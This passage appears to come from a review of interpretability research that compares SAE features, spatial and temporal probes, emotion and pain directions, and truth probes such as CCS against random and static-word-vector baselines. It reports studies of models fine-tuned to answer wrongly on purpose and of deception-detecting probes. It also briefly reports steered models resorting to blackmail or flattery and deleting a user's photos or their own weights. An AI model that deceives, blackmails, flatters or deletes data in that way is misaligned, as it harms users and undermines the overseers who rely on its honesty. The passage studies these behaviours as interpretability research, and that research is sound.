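SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a person's profession from a biography or the language of a text. Step 3 searches the whole dictionary, but luck has little effect on the score. With 4,000 training examples per task, the best chance correlation among 73,728 features would be only about 0.07, and the score comes from 1,000 separate texts. A random feature can still score well if the activations contain information about the concept, because most directions through them will then correlate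 with it slightly, and a search will find those that correlate most.

### SAEs trained on randomised networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. Some copies had the original weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and some of these kept the trained token vectors. Another control kept the trained network but replaced each token's vector with fresh noise at every occurrence, so no token had a consistent representation.

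They then scored 100 features from each SAE for automatic interpretability. A language model read the texts on which a feature was most active and wrote a description of what the feature responds to. Given only the description, a language model then predicted whether highlighted words in other examples had activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the AUROC curves for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was larger for the smallest models.

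The features themselves differed between the trained and randomised networks. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of the tokens that activate each feature, which is zero if only one token does. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks. It stayed lower in the randomised ones, because many features responded to a single word or fragment, such as "trainers", "papers" or "Fest". One feature of the trained network responded to "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development. As the previous section explained, random layers largely preserve word identity, so an SAE can find features for single words even in a network that has learned nothing.

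Such features are ideal for automatic interpretability, because "the word *papers*" is an easy description to write and to check. They are much less useful for sparse probing. Suppose a feature is active only on the word "hospital", which appears in 20% of nurses' biographies and 2% of other people's. With equal numbers of each, a probe that uses this feature alone would be right 59% of the time, however accurate the feature's description. A higher score takes a feature that responds to many different signs of the profession. (For some tasks a common word is enough. A feature for "der" would go a long way towards recognising German.)

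Karvonen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 features on one layer of Pythia-1B, before and after the network's own training. The trained network's features scored significantly higher on sparse probing but only slightly higher on automatic interpretability. Probes on the residual stream itself, rather than on SAE features, reached 94% accuracy for the trained network and 84% for the random one, so the random network's activations already contained much of the information the tasks needed. Its SAE did not gather that information into individual features, which did about as well as values taken directly from the residual stream, or worse.

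The random network did better on one SAEBench measure, which tests whether removing the features for one class worsens only the probe for that class. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing networks this way, because the random network's probes were less accurate to begin with.

Testing whether features recur across SAEs separates trained from random networks more sharply. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the SAEs' random starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a feature pointing in a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. For a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that recurred in almost every SAE fell sharply, but automatic interpretability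 scores could still be high.

Recurrence is good evidence that a feature reflects something about the network and not just the SAE's starting point, but it doesn't measure the feature's importance. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another SAE, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. They attribute this to the dominant direction, which an SAE can rebuild from many combinations of features. When they removed that direction before training the SAEs, most of the top 50 recurred.

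### Features with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- With a frozen decoder, every feature keeps a random direction $d_j$, but the encoder still learns when to activate it.
- With a frozen encoder, a random direction determines what activates each feature. The SAE learns only the activation threshold and the decoder.
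- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point has to stay at 0.8 or more.

They also measured causal editing. For example, they replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others. These are averages over three training runs for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

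| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Their summary, however, takes the best baseline separately for each measure, and no single baseline matched full training on all of them. They also ran 30 significance tests, covering two SAE designs, three layers in two models and five frozen variants (two of the baselines had two kinds of random start). Full training was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on sparse probing with one feature and in 20 on causal editing. The results vary a lot by baseline:

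| Baseline | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Frozen decoder | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

For sparse probing, the frozen encoder is the most informative baseline because the encoder determines the feature values that the probe uses. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn which inputs should activate each feature, so its good probing scores don't show that random features are as good as learned ones. The frozen encoder scores 0.638, close to the 0.65 that SAEBench reports for probing individual coordinates of the same model's activations at the same layer.

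The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random, because its directions still have plenty of room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that they have practically no chance of reaching any particular true feature, but a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. When the minimum cosine was raised to 0.95, the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637, though the encoder was still free to learn.

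A non-significant difference between two sets of three runs is weak evidence that they are equal. The fully trained SAE had the higher average in all 30 comparisons on sparse probing and in 28 on causal editing. But one of those comparisons was against a frozen decoder that had collapsed to an explained variance of zero, and the 30 comparisons are not independent because each fully trained SAE appears in five of them.

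Causal editing is informative in only one of the three settings. In the other two, all the SAEs, trained or frozen, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve every other fact but never change the intended one. The edits did work at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and there the soft-frozen decoder did as well as full training. This may be partly because the method trains a mask to choose which features to swap, and a trained mask can select useful combinations even if no single feature matches a fact.

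These results show that a score is hard to interpret without its frozen baseline, not that SAE features are no better than random ones. A single-feature probing accuracy of 0.72 is much less impressive next to 0.64 than next to 0.5. The baseline matters even more for automatic interpretability, where the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

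SAE features can't contain information that the activation lacks, but they could still be better inputs for a probe. If a few features capture a concept, a probe on those features has far fewer weights that can fit noise.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard methods, using 113 datasets and Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the classes. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

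With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage when training examples were scarce (as few as two), classes were very unequal or training labels were wrong. They often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

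Other researchers had earlier found a small advantage for SAE probes that took each feature's maximum over all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of the datasets they tried, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token. When they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens, the 19.6% fell to 8.7%, so much of the apparent advantage had come from using more of the text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that favourable and unfavourable studies also differ in the features they select and the classifiers they train, so their results need not contradict each other.

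Later work mostly agrees with Kantamneni and colleagues. A new SAE design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat older ones on SAEBench's sparse probing but improved only marginally on the 113 datasets. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations with known features, so faulty labels could not affect the comparison. Ordinary logistic probes reached an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE.

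SAE features may still help researchers find confounds, because researchers can look up what activates them. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but activated mainly on punctuation. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues could have found this confound without an SAE, since their ordinary probe was also most active on punctuation when they ran it on other text. Existing descriptions of the features made it quicker to spot.

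### Which claims about features hold up

The evidence suggests that SAEs trained on real language models find features that random networks lack. These features respond to a wider range of words, recur more often when researchers retrain the SAE, and individually predict concepts better than features from random networks. High explained variance or a convincing automatic description doesn't show that a particular feature differs from random ones in these ways. There is also no good evidence that SAE features generally detect known concepts better than an ordinary probe does.

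A claim that one feature represents a concept such as deception therefore needs its own baselines. The researcher can run the same search on an SAE trained on a randomised network and on an SAE with a frozen encoder, then compare the best feature from each with the original feature on held-out data. She should also check that the original feature responds to the concept in other wordings and languages. If it outperforms the random features but doesn't respond to other wordings or languages, she may have found a feature for a particular phrase, as with "living room".

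## Do probes show knowledge of places, dates and emotions, or only which words go together?

A probe for emotions can have the same weakness as the "living room" feature. People describe fear and gratitude in different words, so a probe may need only the words to tell them apart. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to classify short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions. They chose the layer and penalty by cross-validation and compared the result with simpler methods on 800 held-out descriptions:

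| Method | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on averaged token embeddings | 54.5% |
| Word counts | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The probe far outperformed the shuffled-label baseline, but a classifier that only counts words achieved 83% of the probe's margin over guessing. The probe's remaining nine-point lead is too large to be luck with 800 test items, so the activations do add some information beyond word counts. How much they add depends on the emotions being compared. The probe distinguished "devastated" from "sad" almost nine points better than word counts did, but distinguished "afraid" from "terrified" about a point worse.

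An input baseline predicts the label without processing the sentence as a whole. It can use word counts, the average of the network's own token embeddings (its vectors before the first layer), or the average of static word vectors from a separate, much simpler model such as GloVe, which learns only from how often words occur near each other in a large body of text. All three ignore word order, so they cannot distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

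Static vectors are the hardest of the three baselines to beat when the inputs are names. A word-count classifier can't use a name that is missing from its training data. But the static vector for "Marseille" is similar to the one for "Lyon", because the two names occur with many of the same words, so a probe trained on Lyon can make a reasonable prediction about Marseille.

### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

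Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, made the best-known claim of this kind. They asked whether language models learn only a huge collection of superficial statistics or coherent representations of the world, and they found evidence for the latter. They ran names through Llama-2, recorded the activation at the last token and trained ridge probes to predict coordinates or dates. These are the held-out R² values for the smallest and largest models:

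| Dataset | Items | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

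With this many examples, chance can't explain the scores. Probes with a hidden layer scored only slightly higher than linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models hold linear representations of space and time and have "basic ingredients of a world model".

They also described how the conclusion could be wrong. Suppose the network has a separate direction for each country but doesn't represent location. A probe can then multiply each country's direction by that country's latitude and add up the results. It would put every place at the centre of its country, and the resulting map would come from the probe's training labels.

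Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out. For each place, they measured the error as the share of all places that the probe put closer to that place's correct location than it put the place itself. Random predictions would give an error of 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe had seen no places in the country. The probes tended to put an unseen country in the right direction from the centre of the training data but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence that the model had learned spatial features, and noted that a hierarchy of regions that cross borders could produce the same result.

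They did not run an input baseline on these datasets. One seems necessary because about a quarter of the worldwide places had a state or province in their names, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

### The same names without a language model

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, supplied the missing baseline for worldwide places and historical figures. Barenholtz kept the original method, including the ridge probe and the training and test items, but used the average of the static vectors of the words in each name as input. The 300-dimensional vectors from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText gave an R² of 0.50–0.59 for places and 0.42–0.57 for year of death. The word vectors in the earlier experiment with randomised Pythia networks gave a similar R² for places, about 0.45.

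So averaged word vectors achieve more than half of Llama-2's R² on these tasks. Llama-2's larger number of dimensions does not explain the rest, because when Barenholtz reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's activations to 300 dimensions, its R² for places fell only from 0.88 to about 0.86.

The words in a name can be a poor guide to what it refers to. "Cambridge" is a city in England and another in Massachusetts, and the average of "Carl" and "Sagan" says little about an astronomer. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and from its links with other articles. The comparison covers the 89% of places and 63% of figures that have such a vector:

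| Input to the probe | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Year of death: R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
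| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia-2.8B on places and Llama-2-7B on year of death by R², but they compare less well by median error. Pythia's median error on places is half theirs. R² is calculated from squared errors, so predicting the wrong continent for a minority of places can cancel out greater precision on the rest.

The article vectors are also a different kind of baseline from word counts. Each vector summarises how Wikipedia writes about a city or person that someone has already matched to the name. A language model gets only the name and must get the rest from its weights. If Llama-2 does as well from the name alone, it must have stored a lot of information about the person. The result therefore counts against the idea that only a timeline could produce such scores, but the model could still know roughly when people lived.

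### Inside countries and centuries

Barenholtz argues that most of the language models' advantage comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Predicting the average coordinates of each place's country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. For year of death, knowing the century gives an R² of almost exactly 1, because the dates span nearly 2,800 years. Any large gain in R² must therefore come from putting items in the right group, whatever the model represents.

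A better test of a map is whether the probe orders places correctly within a country. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predictions and the true coordinates, then correlated what was left. The correlations for latitude and longitude were 0.35 and 0.23 for Llama-2-7B, and 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. On this evidence, probes on all the representations order places poorly within countries, though those on Llama-2 do best.

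But a probe trained on the whole world has little reason to learn such small differences. In a further analysis, Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear model could predict from the country and then trained a new probe:

| Llama-2-7B activations | R² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Country removed | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
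| Country and static-vector content removed | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.39 |

Geographic information can remain even when R² is only 0.01. About 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries, so a correlation of 0.55 within countries corresponds to an overall R² of about 0.01. The activations evidently contain more about positions within countries than the first probe used, and most of it remains after the static-vector content is removed. This is the best evidence in Barenholtz's data that Llama-2 has geographic information beyond both country membership and the associations in static word vectors.

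The same procedure did not help with dates. The correlation within centuries was 0.12 for the original probe and 0.13 after removing the century. As far as linear probes can detect, the model represents roughly which century a historical figure belongs to, but very little about where the figure falls within that century.

Gurnee and Tegmark's results for the United States also suggest that probes find more detail than country membership, since the R² was still 0.80–0.86 even though every place was in the same country. But the probes could be relying on state membership in that dataset, as they could on country membership in the worldwide one. Barenholtz did not test static vectors on the US dataset, so it isn't known how much of the score they would reproduce. In New York City, even the largest model had an R² of only 0.36, and leaving out a whole borough brought the error to 0.43, not far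 from the 0.5 of random predictions.

Barenholtz also held out whole continents, and the probes failed on every representation. For Llama-2, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and the median longitude error was 152 degrees with the Americas held out. This test is harsh because the probe has to extrapolate to longitudes far outside its training data, so it might fail even if the model has a usable map. Testing static vectors with single countries held out would give results that are easier to compare with Gurnee and Tegmark's.

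Holding out periods of history separated the representations more clearly. Barenholtz divided the figures into five periods by year of death and predicted each from the other four. R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for GloVe, Word2Vec and the article vectors. The article vectors had the lowest value, −0.27, although they had nearly matched Llama-2 with a random split. The sets of figures differ somewhat because many figures have no article vector. The language models' advantage is small in absolute terms, but it is in generalising to unfamiliar dates, which is closer to what people mean by a timeline.

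### Why word associations contain a map

One reply to Barenholtz is that static vectors are not free of knowledge about the world, because people wrote the text from which they were learned, and much of that text describes the world. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* had already suggested that models could pick up geography from patterns of words that occur together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how this can happen. They assume that the probability of two place names or dates occurring near each other depends on how common each one is and on the distance between them:

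$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\, C(\lvert x_i - x_j\rvert)$$

Here $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$, $x_i$ is its position on the map or timeline, and $C$ is a function that usually falls with distance. Models such as Word2Vec learn the main patterns in a table of these co-occurrences. If the positions are evenly spaced, the patterns are waves. When the words are years, the principal components of their vectors are sines and cosines of the date, and the slowest waves have the largest amplitude. A linear probe can add waves of different frequencies to approximate the date, as a Fourier series approximates a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that the probe's error falls as it uses more components. They also find similar slow waves across the map of the United States, both in word vectors and in a language model's activations.

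The pattern doesn't depend only on two dates or places being mentioned together. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the statistics of English Wikipedia, and the vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words preserve the order, since "ski" occurs more often with December and "beach" with August. Similarly, Barenholtz found that the vectors for places further east were closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", while the vectors for places further west were closer to those for the names of American universities.

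Word associations that weaken smoothly with distance contain an approximate map, so "map or word associations" is partly a false choice. The waves may also explain why probes failed on unseen continents, since a sum of waves can follow a straight line within the range of the training data and depart from it outside that range. The static baseline can test whether the language model's computation adds to these associations, and for places it clearly does. When Barenholtz gave a probe both GloVe's static vectors and Llama-2's activations, R² was 0.88 for each coordinate, compared with 0.47 and 0.53 for GloVe alone. In conditional probing, this difference measures what the activations add.

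### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz applied the same baseline to two claims about internal states. Tagliabue and colleagues had reported a "pain axis" in 25 language models. By Barenholtz's account, they built it by comparing sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:" with others about fear, negative emotions like sadness, painless sensations and neutral events. The axis separated pain sentences from the others with a held-out AUROC of 0.91–1.00. An independent review had found that classifying the sentences by keywords reached at most 0.73, and concluded that the separation was not lexical.

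Averaged static vectors reached 0.85–0.88, so keywords were too weak a baseline to support that conclusion. Static vectors capture associations between words, such as "knife" and "wound", that a keyword list misses. The models still did better, particularly at separating sentences about pain from sentences about intense positive experiences. Static vectors reached an AUROC of only 0.66–0.71 on that comparison, whereas Tagliabue and colleagues reported separation in every model.

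They had also argued that the direction was specific to pain because it was not very similar to the direction for fear. In a second version of their work, they showed that the low similarity depended on the comparison sentences. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.12 when the controls included fear sentences and 0.58 when both directions used only neutral controls. Static vectors gave almost the same pattern, with values near zero in the first case and 0.54–0.61 in the second. The low similarity in the original comparison is therefore no evidence that a model represents pain in particular.

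The emotion claim came from Sofroniew and colleagues, who found directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. To ensure that the directions encoded concepts and not words, they had the model write stories about each emotion without naming it or using a synonym. Those stories are unpublished, so Barenholtz tested 709 stories that another model had written for 12 emotions under the same rule. Averaged static vectors assigned 41–51% of held-out stories to the right emotion, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common one. A story can convey an emotion without naming it, for example by describing a desperate man who has lost his job and faces arrest.

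Directions built only from the static vector of each emotion's name, without any stories, still got 28–33% right, so banning the name from the stories doesn't remove the lexical explanation. But Barenholtz did not run a language model on these stories, so the test doesn't measure how much Claude's activations would add. Bollepally and colleagues compared static vectors with a model's activations on the same texts and found that the activations added nine points.

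### Changing the representation

Barenholtz explicitly sets aside causal and behavioural evidence, but some exists for both pain and emotion. According to Barenholtz, Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion directions changed how often Claude resorted to blackmail or flattery, and models pushed along the pain axis chose to delete a user's photos or their own weights. Static vectors can't reproduce these effects. But the interventions show only that a direction affects behaviour, and a direction that encodes the vocabulary of pain could also do that.

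The early evidence for knowledge of places and dates was limited. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed a single "time neuron" in Llama-2-7B at different values, which changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Switching off one "space neuron" worsened predictions most in descriptions of climate, and switching off another worsened them most where the next word was often "Europe". These neurons affect the model's predictions, but the effects are consistent with it representing either regions or coordinates.

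Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) intervened on spatial representations more directly in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, using sentences such as "The cup is above the table". They added a direction for a spatial relation to Llama-3.2-3B's activations and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74% of cases, ranging from 100% for "above" to 5% for "behind". However, they counted an answer as correct if it contained the right word, so a direction that only made the model more likely to produce the word "above" would also count as a success. The sentences also name the relation, so a classifier using only word counts could probably achieve much of their probes' near-perfect accuracy.

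An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, used tasks in which the model has to work out the answer, such as following a list of movements and giving the final position. Replacing activations in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B with ones from a different position shifted the answers towards that position. Removing sparse autoencoder features associated with position lowered accuracy by 14.5%, while removing unrelated features had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses spatial information, but weaker evidence that it has a general map, because different kinds of spatial task shared only 12–18% of the important features. An and colleagues also report a 29% drop for tasks about orientation, but the model's accuracy on those was already close to chance.

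*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment on 11 models that process images. Changing the part of the activations that encodes an object's position reversed a median of 64.6% of the models' judgements about where the object was, well above the rate for random interventions. Word associations are a less likely explanation for this result, because the position comes from a picture.

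Other results are incomplete evidence that models use an internal map. De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, replaced Gemma 2 2B's activations for phrases like "two hundred miles from" with those for "near". The largest effects were on the number, in the first layers, which shows where the model processes the phrase but not whether it uses a map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) found that a probe could predict the coordinates of unseen Manhattan intersections from a transformer's features with an R² of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained network. The paper shows that the transformer makes causal use of a separate signal for the direction of the goal, but not that it uses this map of coordinates.

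### Telling a map from word associations

Barenholtz recommends reporting every such probe's results alongside results from static vectors on the same items, and asking what kind of advantage the language model has as well as how large it is. Training probes on places within one country, and comparing the model with static vectors there, would test for detail that country membership can't provide. Excluding some countries or periods from the probe's training data, while keeping those around them, would test whether the geometry extends beyond the labels the probe has seen.

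Avoiding a trained probe also helps, though it solves a different problem. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the vectors of a few early texts from those of a few late ones and used the difference as a time axis. With so few labelled examples, the procedure can hardly have learned the geometry itself. But the texts included presidential speeches, and speeches from 1990 and 2015 differ in vocabulary, so the result still needs an input baseline.

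Examples in which the facts conflict with the usual associations would be more decisive. Barenholtz suggests items whose described location or date differs from what one would expect from the name. A passage could describe a town called Paris in Texas, or an invented town two hours' drive north of a real one. A probe trained on static word vectors would place the first town near France, and there would be no vector for the second. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the related question of whether models can describe locations for which they had no direct training examples.

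A model with an internal map should also give consistent answers after an intervention. If a researcher shifts a city's activation east along the probe's longitude direction, the model's answers about the city's time zone, nearest neighbours and distance from the coast should change together. If only the country name changes, the direction probably encodes the country. Repeating the test with the difference between two countries' average activations would show whether the longitude direction has any effect beyond that of changing the country.

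## Do probes for truth, deception and evaluation awareness survive?

A researcher can look up a city's longitude, but there is no reference work on what a language model believes. If she trains a truth probe on labels from people, the probe may learn what people would say, which is no help when the model knows something they don't. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to find truth without labels. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, describe how it works:

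1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record an activation for each.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and divide by their standard deviation, then do the same for the "No" activations. This removes the constant difference between texts that end in "Yes" and texts that end in "No".
3. Train a linear probe that gives each text a probability $p$ of being true. For each pair of texts $x^+$ and $x^-$, the loss is

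$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

4. Answer "yes" to a question if $p(x^+)$ is greater than $p(x^-)$.
5. Compare the answers with known labels, and swap them all if fewer than half are right.

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second term stops the probe from giving both texts a probability of 0.5. Step 5 is necessary because a probe that labels every statement incorrectly can have as low a loss as one that labels every statement correctly.

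### Random directions

CCS probes often reached high accuracy, but 50% can be too low a baseline for judging them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) cites Roger's finding that some probes with random weights score well when the researcher chooses only their sign. On some easy datasets, random directions had an average accuracy of 75%.

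Choosing the sign can't account for much of this. If a probe's answers to 100 questions were coin tosses, picking the better of the two signs would give an average accuracy of 54%. The normalisation in step 2 matters more, because without it the difference between "Yes" and "No" could dominate every pair, and a random direction would then give nearly all the questions the same answer.

A rough calculation shows what 75% implies. Suppose the difference between the two normalised activations in a pair is $t\,v + e$, where $t$ is $+1$ if the correct answer is yes and $-1$ if it is no, $v$ is a fixed vector, and $e$ is everything else. Let $s$ be the length of $v$ divided by the typical length of $e$. If $e$ is spread over many dimensions, random directions with the better sign have an average accuracy of

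$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan(s)}{\pi}$$

This is 75% when $s = 1$, so the correct answer would have to account for about half of the variance in the differences. Burns similarly replied to Roger that the success of random directions is further evidence that truth is prominent in the activations. He also noted that going from 75% to 95%, as CCS did in the best cases, removes four-fifths of the errors, and he doubted that random directions would do so well on most models and datasets.

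Roger also found at least 20 mutually perpendicular directions that were about as accurate as the CCS direction, and concluded that it might be hard to tell which one corresponds to the model's beliefs. Burns suggested that these directions might all separate the same two clusters, since many hyperplanes can separate two distant clusters in a high-dimensional space. In either case, the right baseline for CCS is a random direction with its sign chosen to give the higher accuracy, and CCS clearly beats it.

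That comparison is still not evidence about truth in particular, because the calculation works for any yes-or-no property that accounts for half of the variance, even one unrelated to the correct answer.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss doesn't favour truth either. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature $h$ of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. With $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$, both terms of the loss are zero because the probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0.

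The theorem shows that such a probe exists, but not that it is linear or that training would find it. On the training questions, however, requiring the probe to be linear often rules out little. When there are fewer than half as many questions as dimensions, a linear probe can come arbitrarily close to almost any $h$, for the same reason that it can fit random labels.

In practice, what an unsupervised probe detects depends on which feature is most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, by classifying film reviews as positive or negative. With the usual prompts, CCS and two standard clustering methods classified the reviews well. They then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, and accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. The clustering methods separated the prompts by the added word instead, as did many of the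 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights.

A more realistic version added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice to each review, and the methods learned to predict that opinion. On an instruction-tuned model, the result was as clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's views without giving her answer. According to *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk about the work, Alice was an anti-capitalist who always answered wrongly about companies and correctly about everything else. About half of the CCS probes learned her answers.

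These prompts show that CCS's success depends on truth happening to be the most prominent difference. They were designed to distract the probes, so they don't show that CCS finds the wrong feature in ordinary data. *Still no lie detector for language models*, by Levinstein and Herrmann, reports that both CCS and a truth probe that Azaria and Mitchell trained with labels in 2023 failed to generalise in basic ways.

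### Models that answer wrongly on purpose

Mallen and colleagues provide the best evidence that a probe can track the truth when the model's output doesn't. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model with "Bob" in the prompt accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained linear probes only on prompts containing "Alice" and tested them on prompts containing "Bob".

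They measured how far each probe's AUROC moved from that of a probe trained on Bob's mistaken answers towards that of a probe trained on correct answers. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of texts like those in CCS, covered 89% of this distance. It covered 75% when trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones. The two reference AUROCs were about 0.53 and 0.87, so 75% corresponds to an AUROC just under 0.8. Probes generalised best from middle layers and less predictably from later ones.

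Random directions sometimes did reasonably well here too, but they can't explain an average result this good. CCS did worse than the supervised methods. It covered 54% of the distance when trained on Alice's easy questions and only 15% when trained on everyone's, even though the researchers used the correct labels to choose its sign. This fits the experiments with Alice's opinion in film reviews, because Bob's mistaken answers give CCS another prominent feature to find.

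Mallen and colleagues also point out an ambiguity in their training data. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is always the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained on them could learn to track either one. In most of their experiments, the probe tracked the correct answer. With other models and tasks, probes have instead tracked the answer the model was about to give.

### When two labels never disagree

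*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this ambiguity in a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and someone who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting the letter.

On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the task prescribes are the same. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. If two labels agree on every example in a dataset, anything computed from the activations and labels is identical for both, including the held-out score, the shuffled scores and the p-value. A permutation test rules out luck, but neither it nor a larger test set of the same kind can show which of the two labels the probe detects.

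On rival trials, the two labels are always opposite, and for any fixed probe

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1$$

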